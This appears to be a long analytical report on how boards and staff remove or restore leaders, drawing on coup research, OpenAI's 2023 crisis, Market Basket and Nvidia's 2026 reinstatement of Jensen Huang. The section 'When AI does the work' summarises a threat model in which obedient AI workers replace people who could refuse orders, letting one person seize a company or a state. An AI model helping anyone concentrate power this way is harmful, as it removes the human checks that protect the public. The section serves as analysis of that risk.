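Expectations still matter here, but they depend on the stakes. Boix and Svolik argue that a rebellion's success depends on facts such as who holds power and what people gain by staying loyal, and much less on a signal that everyone happens to rally around. Singh gives such signals more weight. They differ partly because Singh studies the hours after an attempt begins, when it is too late to change what most people stand to gain. A board still has to decide whether the announcement or the stakes matter more. If Singh is right, a well-staged announcement can make a dismissal succeed even if most of the staff dislike it, whereas Boix and Svolik's argument implies that no announcement will be enough if the dismissal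 costs most of the staff a great deal of money.

Their model also explains how regular meetings help. A ruler promises to share the proceeds of power, but in a bad year there is nothing to share, and only the ruler knows whether the year was bad. Allies who receive nothing can't tell misfortune from cheating. If they rebel every time, they bring down honest rulers, but if they never rebel, they invite cheating. Regular meetings under known rules, Svolik's remedy for secrecy, help them tell the difference. If the ruler withholds the accounts or stops calling meetings, all the members see it at once, and each knows that the others have noticed. The allies can then threaten to rebel only against a ruler who cheats, which gives the ruler more reason to take the threat seriously.

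In the model, however, meetings help only while the allies already have enough combined power to remove the ruler. A ruler who becomes too powerful for them to remove can ignore or abolish the council. Boix and Svolik find that dictators who governed through such institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. Some of this difference may be due to the balance of power that allowed the institutions to survive.

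A company's board is better placed to act together than a dictator's allies, because it has a legal right to meet and ask questions. That right helps little if the directors don't use it. OpenAI's directors met but lacked much of the information about the company, and one of them learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### Why the staff coordinated and the board did not

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 coordinated with one another by signing a document. Almost nobody else knew, so a manager who shared their doubts had no way of knowing that anyone else did. The first public acts that manager saw after the announcement were resignations in support of Altman. The directors also made a mistake that Singh describes in Turkey, because nobody the staff trusted publicly vouched for the decision. Mira Murati, whom they chose as interim chief executive, would not sign their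 second statement.

Altman's supporters could organise more freely because they had no secret to keep. The board had already used its main power against him by firing him, and warning the directors of a revolt only put more pressure on them. The staff letter showed who had signed, starting with Murati, and a count that kept rising. About two thirds of the company had signed by the time the letter became public, so anyone willing to sign once half had done so could now sign, knowing that colleagues saw the same number. Staff also had less to lose by signing. If Microsoft's job offer reduced the loss from backing a failed revolt to a quarter of the gain from a successful one, then under the joining rule a person would need only a 20 percent chance of success to sign.

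Coordination explains how quickly the revolt spread better than it explains why employees sided with Altman. Most may simply have wanted him back, and a public count would have helped them act together whatever their reasons. But Kuran's argument also applies to signatures. By Monday evening, even an employee who was glad to see Altman go had good reason to sign, because a missing name would have stood out. The final signing rate of 97 percent therefore doesn't measure how many employees privately supported him.

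### Secrecy or support

People planning to remove a leader need allies, but each person they approach may warn the leader. Suppose a removal has a 20 percent chance of success if the planners consult nobody, each person they consult adds 6 percentage points, and a leader who hears of the plan always stops it. The best number of people to consult then depends on how likely each one is to warn the leader.

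| People consulted | Chance of success if nobody warns the leader | Overall chance if each has a 10% risk of warning the leader | Overall chance if each has a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 28% | 65% |

Going from five people to ten slightly lowers the overall chance if the risk is 10 percent, but raises it by 20 percentage points if the risk is 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why consulting widely can be good advice in some companies and telling nobody can be good advice in others.

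Ilya Sutskever believed that if OpenAI's board had consulted senior staff first, as its critics say it should have, Altman would have acted against the directors before they could vote. He had grounds to believe this, since Altman had to win over only one of the four directors. Sutskever himself changed sides within days of the dismissal, and might well have done so sooner if Altman had been able to argue with him before the vote.

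That reply justifies keeping the plan secret until the vote, but it doesn't show that the dismissal was worth attempting. If one conversation with Altman could have ended the board's majority for removing him, that majority was unlikely to last through a weekend of pressure from the whole company.

The danger of a leak also depends on how much a warned leader can do. A dictator can have the plotters arrested that night, but a chief executive has to persuade directors, rally staff or find votes to change the board, which takes time and may fail. If a warned leader could stop only half of the removals that would otherwise have succeeded, consulting ten people, each with a 10 percent risk of alerting the leader, would leave a 54 percent chance of success, against 28 percent in the table. Directors with secure seats and a vote or two to spare can therefore risk consulting more people than OpenAI's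 could.

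## What employee loyalty rests on and how AI labour changes it

OpenAI's staff organised quickly in November 2023 because they could see one another's signatures, but that doesn't explain why they wanted Sam Altman back. Employees stand by a leader for several reasons, and a board that misjudges those reasons will prepare for the wrong kind of resistance.

### Four sources of loyalty

Employees can be loyal for financial reasons. If their shares or bonuses will be worth more under the current leader, they have a reason to defend that leader, whether or not they like the person. Loyalty can also come from belief in the leader or in a mission that the leader seems to serve. But if employees who believe in the mission think the chief executive has betrayed it, they may want a replacement more than anyone.

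A workforce can also become more loyal through selection, meaning who joins and who stays. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees support the chief executive and 40 don't. Twenty of the critics leave, and the company replaces them with people who applied because they admire the chief executive. Support rises to 80 percent without anyone changing their mind.

Pressure from colleagues affects what people express more than what they think. An employee who doubts the leader may still sign a letter of support because everyone around them has signed it.

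| Source | What would suggest it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Support rises with the size of a person's shareholding and falls once they have sold | People with nothing at stake are just as loyal |
| Belief | Support continues when people's money is safe either way | Support vanishes once someone guarantees the value of their shares |
| Selection | Support rises after critics leave, and people the leader hired are more loyal than people the leader inherited | The same individuals have become more loyal over time |
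| Pressure | Public support is much higher than support in an anonymous survey | The two are about the same |

These sources of loyalty are hard to separate because they overlap. The employees with the most shares have often worked at a company longest, and they may have stayed because they believe in it. A fair test of how much money affects loyalty would compare two employees who joined in the same month, one of whom had since sold most of their shares.

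Because so few people at OpenAI did not sign, the order of signing would be better evidence of why people signed than a comparison of signers with non-signers. If money mattered most, the largest shareholders should have signed early. If pressure mattered most, late signatures should have clustered in teams whose managers had already signed.

### Staff who are also shareholders

Loyalty that comes from money can threaten a company's mission as well as its board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, bases this argument on an idea by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who asked why listed companies with a social purpose tend to lose that purpose.

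Suppose a bidder offers a high price for such a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder with a few hundred shares can't decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and accept the money. If most shareholders do the same, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Their remedies, such as shares with extra votes, take power away from ordinary shareholders.

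OpenAI and Anthropic took precautions of this kind, but according to the chapter, they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited what shareholders could do but gave valuable stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", profit if the company grows, as shareholders do, but unlike most shareholders they can also cripple it by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

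Shares also change how much risk employees want the company to take. Suppose a cautious strategy would keep a company's value at $80 billion, while a riskier one has an even chance of making it worth $200 billion or nothing. An employee whose shares would be worth $800,000 under the cautious strategy would average $1 million under the riskier one. If the riskier strategy fails, they can probably find another job quickly, because AI developers are in demand. An employee who receives only a salary would lose their job if the strategy failed and gain nothing if it succeeded.

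The chapter presents its account of what happened at OpenAI as speculation, and its argument has a gap. Equity gives employees a reason to support whoever they expect to make the company most valuable, so they would welcome a dismissal if they expected a successor to do better. The argument therefore explains resistance to a dismissal for the sake of a mission much better than resistance to a dismissal for poor results.

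The chapter also assumes that start-ups usually pay in shares because they are short of cash, which is less true of the largest AI companies now. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It could afford to pay much more in cash, although rivals who offer shares might then attract its staff. The chapter suggests linking share awards to safety goals, but whoever measured safety would have great influence over pay, and some harms might appear years after the shares had vested.

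### One employee and the tender offer

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company had a tender offer pending, which is an arranged sale in which employees and other shareholders of a private company can sell shares to investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that employees had had few earlier chances to sell, and that after the dismissal outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

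With Altman back, the sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. That is an increase of about 176 percent, not nearly 300 percent as the chapter states. Shares worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth about $360,000 at the old one.

An example with invented figures shows how the sale and Microsoft's job offer worked together. An employee's shares would sell for $1 million if Altman returned. If the dismissal stood, the sale would collapse and the shares would be worth $200,000. The employee would gain $800,000 from Altman's return whether or not they signed the letter, so the value of signing depends on how much one signature raises the chance of his return. If it raises that chance by half a percentage point, signing is worth $4,000.

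Signing is also risky, because the signers would have to resign if the board refused. Suppose the chance of refusal is 20 percent and resigning without another job would cost an employee $400,000, including lost pay. The expected cost of signing is then $80,000. If Microsoft offers a job with matching pay, and resigning costs only $10,000 in disruption, the expected cost falls to $2,000.

The table also shows that one signature is worth $500 if no sale is pending and the employee's shares would lose only $100,000 in value under a new leader.

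| | Without Microsoft's offer | With Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offer at stake | Signing loses $76,000 | Signing gains $2,000 |
| No tender offer at stake | Signing loses $79,500 | Signing loses $1,500 |

An employee might sign and then not resign. But without Microsoft's offer, even someone who saw only a one-in-four chance of resigning would face an expected cost of $20,000, five times what the signature is worth.

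In this example, employees gain financially from signing only when both the sale and the job offer are present, and then by just $2,000. When they lose almost nothing by threatening to resign, a mild liking for Altman or a wish to avoid awkward conversations can be enough to make them sign. A letter that nearly everyone signs under those conditions is good evidence that they preferred Altman's return, or at least preferred to be seen supporting it, but much weaker evidence that they would have given up anything substantial for him.

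### Exit agreements that put shares at risk

The threat of losing OpenAI shares could also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the shares at stake were about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

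Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' shares or keep them out of future sales. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

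The power to keep someone out of a share sale can matter almost as much as the power to cancel their shares. Shares in a private company may be worth millions on paper, but the owner can't turn them into cash without a buyer.

These terms can also affect employees who stay. Former colleagues are often best able to explain why they lost confidence in a leader. If they say nothing, those who remain have less evidence about the leader and may assume the others left happily. Some of the staff's apparent confidence in a leader may therefore depend on money that keeps former colleagues silent.

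### Do employees know who runs the company well?

Employees can have a financial interest in a leader and still be right about that leader's ability. They see the effects of a chief executive's decisions every day, while outside directors may see only a few presentations a year. Employees also far outnumber directors, and many moderately good judges can be very reliable as a group.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. If 701 employees each have a 55 percent chance of judging correctly whether their leader should stay, and each judges independently, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. On this reasoning, four directors should hesitate before overruling 700 employees.

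The result depends on employees judging independently. If the 701 employees follow seven managers, each of whom is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 61 percent of the time. A shared bias is even worse. If everyone's financial stake lowers their accuracy from 55 to 45 percent, the majority will be wrong more than 99 percent of the time, even if all 701 judge independently.

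OpenAI's staff were far from independent judges, since many signed the letter calling for Altman's return when they had money at stake and could see the number of signatures rising. They were also poorly placed to judge the board's main complaint, that Altman had not been candid with the directors, because an engineer can see whether a leader sets sensible priorities but will rarely know what the leader tells the board.

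OpenAI's growth since 2023 can't show whether the staff were right, because nobody knows how the company would have done under someone else. A better test would be a company that later lost a leader its employees had saved.

### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, comes close to this test. It has ninety stores, more than 30,000 employees and annual revenue of almost $8 billion. Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of one of its founders, became chief executive in 2008.

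In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported Demoulas switched sides, which gave a rival branch of the family a majority of the votes. The rival branch installed a new board majority, which fired him. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Demoulas and his three sisters then bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion, using borrowed money, and he returned as chief executive.

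Most of the employees who walked out had no shares to protect, since the family owned the company. But they had a profit-sharing plan and reasons to think Demoulas would continue to treat them well. So a workforce can make considerable sacrifices to defend a leader even when its members hold no equity and no other employer has offered them all jobs.

But the walkout was not purely spontaneous. In a later case, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the judge found that Demoulas had led it while keeping enough distance to deny it (Laster, 2026). Before his dismissal, Demoulas had repeatedly asked his top lieutenant whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him.

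#### The second dismissal

After the buyout, Demoulas fell out with his sisters, who together owned about 60 percent of the company. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters elected three outside directors to the five-member board. Demoulas refused to give them his mobile number and limited nearly all contact to board meetings. In August 2024 the directors gave him a list of concerns about budgets, spending, access to other managers, and who would succeed him. At a meeting the following January, he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

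In April 2025 the directors heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling employees to be ready to choose sides if anything happened to him. Without telling the board, he also approved $15 million in bonuses to thank staff for supporting him in 2014. The directors concluded that he was preparing for another walkout. On 28 May they suspended him with pay, along with his main lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law.

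Demoulas's supporters tried to organise resistance. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, until the company obtained a court order against them. A publicist Demoulas had hired ran a website attacking the directors and listing their contact details. The former head of an insurance company called for a customer boycott in the Boston Globe. But this time the stores stayed open while other executives ran the business, and the board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September.

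The directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm the dismissal. Demoulas argued that they had acted in bad faith to help his sisters. On 20 April 2026 Laster ruled for the directors, finding that they had honestly and rationally concluded that Demoulas's conduct threatened the company. He accepted that Demoulas had run the business well. However, *There's Only One Boss* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that good results do not protect a chief executive from dismissal.

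#### What changed

Before suspending Demoulas in 2025, the directors prepared for resistance. They spoke to a possible interim chief executive, and a recently retired executive told them that a walkout or boycott was unlikely. When they suspended Demoulas, they also suspended the people most likely to organise one. In 2014, by contrast, the new majority fired him soon after taking control.

The walkout could succeed in 2014 partly because Demoulas's sisters joined him in buying out the cousins. The employees could make the company nearly worthless to its majority owners, and Demoulas could offer to buy their shares. In 2025 the sisters were the majority owners, and they also opposed him. One director's planning notes suggested that a single family's stake would cost about $1.2 billion, so buying out all three sisters might have cost more than twice as much as the 2014 deal.

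These changes happened together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Some employees may also have become less loyal to Demoulas over eleven years, or less willing to go without pay. Some loyalty to Market Basket was never loyalty to Demoulas himself. Valley News (2026) quoted a shopper at a 2022 store opening who had always used a rival chain but found Market Basket's prices better. A customer like that has no reason to boycott the store over a chief executive if prices stay low.

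The employees of 2014 seem to have been right about Demoulas's ability. Laster called him an excellent operator, and one of the directors who later dismissed him had graded his management an A. But the company performed well in the months after he left, under its former finance chief. That is a short period, and the company was still benefiting from the stores and habits Demoulas had built up. Even so, a board has reason to treat staff support as evidence that a leader is good at the job, without assuming that nobody else could do it.

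### Leaving or speaking up

Employees who distrust a leader can leave or try to change the organisation from within. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A believable threat to leave can make complaints more effective, but if the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses its most forceful critics. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even after lorries gave its customers an alternative, because the customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries.

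In their letter, OpenAI's employees put pressure on the board by threatening to leave unless it met their demands. Employees who have already resigned can't apply the same pressure, because they can no longer offer to stay if the board agrees.

Several people who worked on AI safety resigned in 2026. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published a post urging others to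 resign too, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Resigning makes a warning more credible because the person gives up a job to deliver it. Robinson's warning also carried weight because of what he had seen through his work. But a resignation can make the leader safer by removing the person who would have acted first. In Granovetter's threshold model, if ten executives want the leader gone but only one will act without waiting for others, that person's resignation leaves nine critics who are all waiting for somebody else to start.

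Staying to object can also be futile. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them, while the officials told themselves they were doing some good. Someone deciding whether to leave an AI company could ask which decisions their objections have changed. If they can't name any, leaving would remove little opposition from the company.

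Bengio's advice would have more effect if many people followed it at once. Suppose a company needs 40 safety researchers and has 50. If two leave each month and are replaced, it never falls short, though the new researchers may be less critical than those who left. If 15 leave on the same day, it has only 35 and must either delay its work or do less testing. A responsible leader would delay, but one who cared little about safety might cut the testing, and the departures would then make the company more dangerous, at least for a while.

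### When AI does the work

A walkout or mass resignation puts pressure on a company only if the company can't manage without the people who leave. AI companies are now automating much of their own work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line themselves.

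In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase over six months is very large.

The code figure makes a walkout look much less threatening. If a company with 1,000 engineers lost 97 percent of them, the remaining 30, working at 45 times the 2024 rate, could contribute as much code as 1,350 engineers did in 2024. A few years ago, losing that many engineers would have stopped the company. The comparison exaggerates how well the company would cope now, because more code is not always more useful and 30 people might struggle to review it all. They might also not understand the systems their former colleagues looked after.

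Companies have a commercial reason to go further. Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The plan could make Anthropic less dependent on its staff even if the company doesn't intend that.

#### Whose consent a leader needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one person would remove that limit on a ruler's power. Strikes and civil disobedience could become ineffective, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped seize power.

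They focus mainly on people using AI more capable than top human experts to take over a state, but one of their scenarios begins inside an AI company. The company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse legal but unethical instructions, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. The company then has AI workers that will carry out orders some of its human engineers would have refused. With fewer people involved, there are also fewer who might tell the board or the public.

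AI systems that refuse some orders could restore part of the check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect pressure on companies to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, and recommend that systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties. These rules would restrain a chief executive only if the company's security kept him or her from obtaining a version without them, so the three researchers want that security to be strong enough to resist senior executives.

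#### Both kinds of staff power weaken

A simple calculation shows how AI labour affects a revolt in support of a leader and a refusal to follow one. Let *V* be what the company would lose if all work stopped, *s* the share of staff who walk out, and *a* the share of their work that AI can continue without them. If *K* is what the people in charge would lose by giving way, they should give way when

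s(1 − a)V > K,

or equivalently when

s > K / [(1 − a)V].

In a revolt against a dismissal, the board is in charge, and *K* is what it thinks it would lose by bringing the leader back. When staff refuse an order, the leader is in charge, and *K* is what the leader would lose by abandoning it. Suppose *V* is 100 and *K* is 30 in both cases.

| Share of the work AI can continue | Share of staff who must walk out |
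|---|---|
| None | More than 30% |
| 50% | More than 60% |
| 60% | More than 75% |
| 70% or more | No walkout is large enough |

Automation weakens both walkouts in support of a leader and refusals to carry out a leader's orders, but it is likely to defeat refusals first. Nearly the whole staff may support a popular leader, as they did Altman, while only a minority may object to a particular order. If 35 percent of staff refuse to work on a dangerous project, they can stop it when AI can do none of their work, but not when it can do half. A walkout by 97 percent would still succeed until AI could do about 69 percent of the work. There could therefore be a period when employees can still force a board to reinstate a leader but can no longer restrain that leader.

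The number of employees can be a misleading measure of their power, because a few people may control work that nobody else can do. If the company needs a small group's approval before it releases a model, that group could stop the release even if AI wrote all the code. Their power lasts only until the company automates their work or changes the rule that requires their approval.

The calculation also assumes that the people in charge can use the AI. A chief executive normally directs the company's systems every day, so automation immediately helps them withstand a refusal. A board that has just dismissed the chief executive has the same advantage only if it, or an interim leader it trusts, can take control of the systems. If the dismissed leader's allies control access, the AI may help the revolt instead, because those allies could walk out and also lock the board out of the AI that was supposed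 to replace them.

AI labour doesn't reduce employees' legal power in the same way. If Anthropic's employees can join the founders in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Mowshowitz concludes, then employees whose work Claude has taken over can still vote as long as they hold their shares. If the company kept fewer employees and only they could vote, each vote would count for more, and whoever decided which employees to keep would also choose the voters.

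AI labour also makes a company more dependent on whoever supplies its computing power. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts. OpenAI also needed hundreds of employees then. As AI replaces more of them, a board or chief executive has less to fear from a walkout and more to fear from a supplier that backs the other side in a dispute.

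## When investors and governments protect a leader and when they turn

An investor, a supplier, a rival employer or a government can decide a leadership dispute without having a vote in it. An *outside patron* is a powerful outsider whose support keeps a leader in place. Patrons sometimes change sides, and they use much the same tools to bring a leader down as to protect one.

### What outsiders control

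| Lever | When it protects the leader | When it works against the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | Investors will make the next payment only if the leader stays | The company needs cash and investors won't pay until the leader goes |
| Computing contracts | The supplier trusts only this leader and may refuse a successor more capacity | The supplier refuses more capacity while the leader remains |
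| Job offers to a whole team | Staff can follow a dismissed leader at little cost | A rival makes the offer to the leader's deputies |
| Share price | It falls after a dismissal | It falls while the leader is in office |
| Lawsuits | Shareholders sue the directors who dismissed the leader | Shareholders sue the leader or challenge the leader's control of board seats |
| Government favour | Officials vouch for the leader or hint at better treatment | Officials investigate the leader or withhold licences |

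Staged funding gives investors the most power when a company is about to run out of money. Suppose a company has $3 billion and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. If the board removes the chief executive and investors refuse to invest more unless the old one returns, the board has three months to change their minds. With $30 billion, it would have two and a half years, which is long enough for a successor to show results.

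A computing supplier can threaten to cut a company off, but it would lose a large customer. A threat to refuse extra capacity is easier to believe because the supplier would lose much less, particularly when other customers are waiting. Job offers cost the employer little unless people accept them. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff mattered even though Microsoft never had to hire them.

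A lawsuit is unlikely to reverse a dismissal quickly. Delaware's courts rarely overrule directors who acted honestly and on good information, as Arthur T. Demoulas found at Market Basket. But an owner with money and patience can wear down an internal check. The law scholars Fried and Reiter describe an example in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. Fried and Reiter call such people *mission guardians*, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put a company's mission above profit. In July 2021 the guardians announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and the two sides sued each other. In 2022, against the guardians' wishes, Unilever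 gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives, and at what cost

Boards of large American companies dismiss only about 2 percent of chief executives a year. In "Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?" (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor used a model to study why the rate is so low. His directors, like those in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, judge the chief executive by the company's results. They dismiss the chief executive when the expected gain from a successor exceeds the cost of the change. The model matches the real dismissal rate only if directors behave as if a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million.

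Taylor concludes that most of this cost reflects entrenchment, not a real loss to shareholders. If a successor would add $150 million to a company's value and the disruption would cost $50 million, shareholders would gain $100 million from a dismissal. But directors who act as if the dismissal would cost $200 million will keep the chief executive. Taylor estimates that removing this reluctance would raise shareholder value by about 3 percent.

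The 2 percent figure depends on which departures count as dismissals, and companies describe many forced departures as retirements or resignations. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen avoid this problem in "Performance-Induced CEO Turnover" (2021) by estimating how many departures would not have happened if the company's shares had done well. For example, if 6 percent of chief executives leave after excellent results but 12 percent leave across all companies, poor performance explains half of all departures. Using data on listed American companies, Jenter and Lewellen estimate that poor performance explains 38 to 55 percent of departures, well above earlier counts of forced departures.

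Chief executives can also lose their jobs over results they did not cause. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that dismissals were more common after a whole industry did badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile roughly doubled the chance of a forced departure. A slump in AI shares should therefore weaken most leaders of AI companies. But it can help a leader who has just been forced out, if investors blame the slump on the departure.

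### Foreign patrons in coups

In February 1964, officers in Gabon seized President Léon M'ba and announced a new government. French troops flew in and restored him within about two days, and he stayed in office until his death in 1967. The coup failed, even though the officers had won in the capital, because M'ba had a foreign patron willing to reverse the result.

A patron can also help plotters by doing nothing. In 1963, generals plotting against President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam wanted to know whether the United States would oppose them and whether its aid would continue. American officials had suspended part of the aid to Diem's government, and they let the generals know that the United States would not oppose a coup. The generals overthrew Diem at the start of November, and the United States recognised the new government within about a week.

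France went further against Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Republic, after supporting him for years. In September 1979, while he was in Libya, French troops took the capital and installed David Dacko. Dacko had been president before Bokassa, so France did not have to look for a successor afterwards. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup because the force came from abroad.

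Domestic and foreign reactions also affect how long a new regime survives after a coup, as Clayton Thyne, Jonathan Powell and colleagues found in "Even Generals Need Friends" (2018). Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans showed in "Coups and Democracy" (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by the new leaders, while most later ones led to competitive elections. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid held elections soonest. Brett Casper (2017) found a higher risk of a coup in countries that signed loan agreements with the International Monetary Fund, and argued that the loan terms limit what a sitting ruler can spend on keeping elites loyal.

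Famous rescues of leaders make patrons seem more powerful than they are, because governments are more likely to send troops where they expect to win. A company's patrons can't send troops, but an interim chief executive still needs something like diplomatic recognition, because customers, lenders and regulators have to treat that person as the one in charge.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days out of office

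Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train and run AI. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and became the best-known executive in the industry, but he had few formal defences against removal. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was the largest individual shareholder but owned less than 4 percent of the company, and that his shares carried no extra votes. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, he could not replace directors who turned against him.

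#### How far the board forced him out

In late October 2026, reporters linked Huang to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying. Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026) describes a board made up mostly of his long-time investors, business partners and friends, who were reluctant even to comment. After the Financial Times reported on 6 November that the relationship had been romantic, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted Huang at his house. Huang admitted an affair that he had denied inside the company since late 2025. Most directors still wanted to stay silent until Teter told them they had to act. They then opened an investigation.

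On 11 November the New York Times reported a second affair, with an Nvidia vice-president. The directors met remotely until late that night and, in Bloomberg's account, left Huang no choice but to resign.

Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator recorded only that the board had accepted Huang's resignation, and gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026). But on 17 November Harvey Jones, the new chair, told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, as quoted in Kahl's *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (2026). The next day Jones told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (2026), an opinion article by Tian and two colleagues at Yale.

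Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and it also reported that Huang had stopped fighting by the end. But Jones spoke of the directors as having acted, and Huang offered to come back within a week. Although Huang legally resigned, the board almost certainly forced him to.

#### The campaign to bring him back

Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive on 12 November. Its shares were down more than 11 percent before the market opened that day (Tangermann, 2026, *Diva Down*). Huang's allies had begun lobbying within hours of his resignation. They included Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, and the investors Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). In public, Baker and Gerstner asked only for a careful search that kept Huang's return open (EconoTimes,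 2026, *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open*).

A petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO had 206,000 signatures by 23 November (Almazora, 2026, *Back by popular demand*). On 15 November, its organisers said that more than 7,500 signers were current Nvidia employees. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) warned that nobody could verify this figure. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025 and has grown since, so the organisers were claiming at most about a fifth of the staff. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that some employees opposed his return. At OpenAI, 97 percent of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit, which puts much more pressure on a board than a petition anyone on the internet can sign.

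At first the directors refused to bring Huang back. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jones opened the quarterly results call on 17 November by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The board had hired a search firm. Quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.84 billion, and Kress told investors, "We've got this." AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that the shares rose 4.5 percent in late trading and that a prediction market put Huang's chance of becoming the next chief executive at 9 percent.

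Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board announced the decision on Monday 23 November and that the shares opened 33 percent higher, at $165.57. By Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, his removal would have counted as a success.

#### President Trump's part

On 10 November, the day before Huang resigned, his friend President Donald Trump urged him to stay, according to a New York Times report relayed by EconoTimes. After returning from China at the end of the following week, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang. Stanciuc reports that Vance then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Kress, who was running the company, had no part in the talks.

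Trump also dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Trump said only that he was "represented" there. The vote took place on Sunday evening (Tangermann, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*, 2026).

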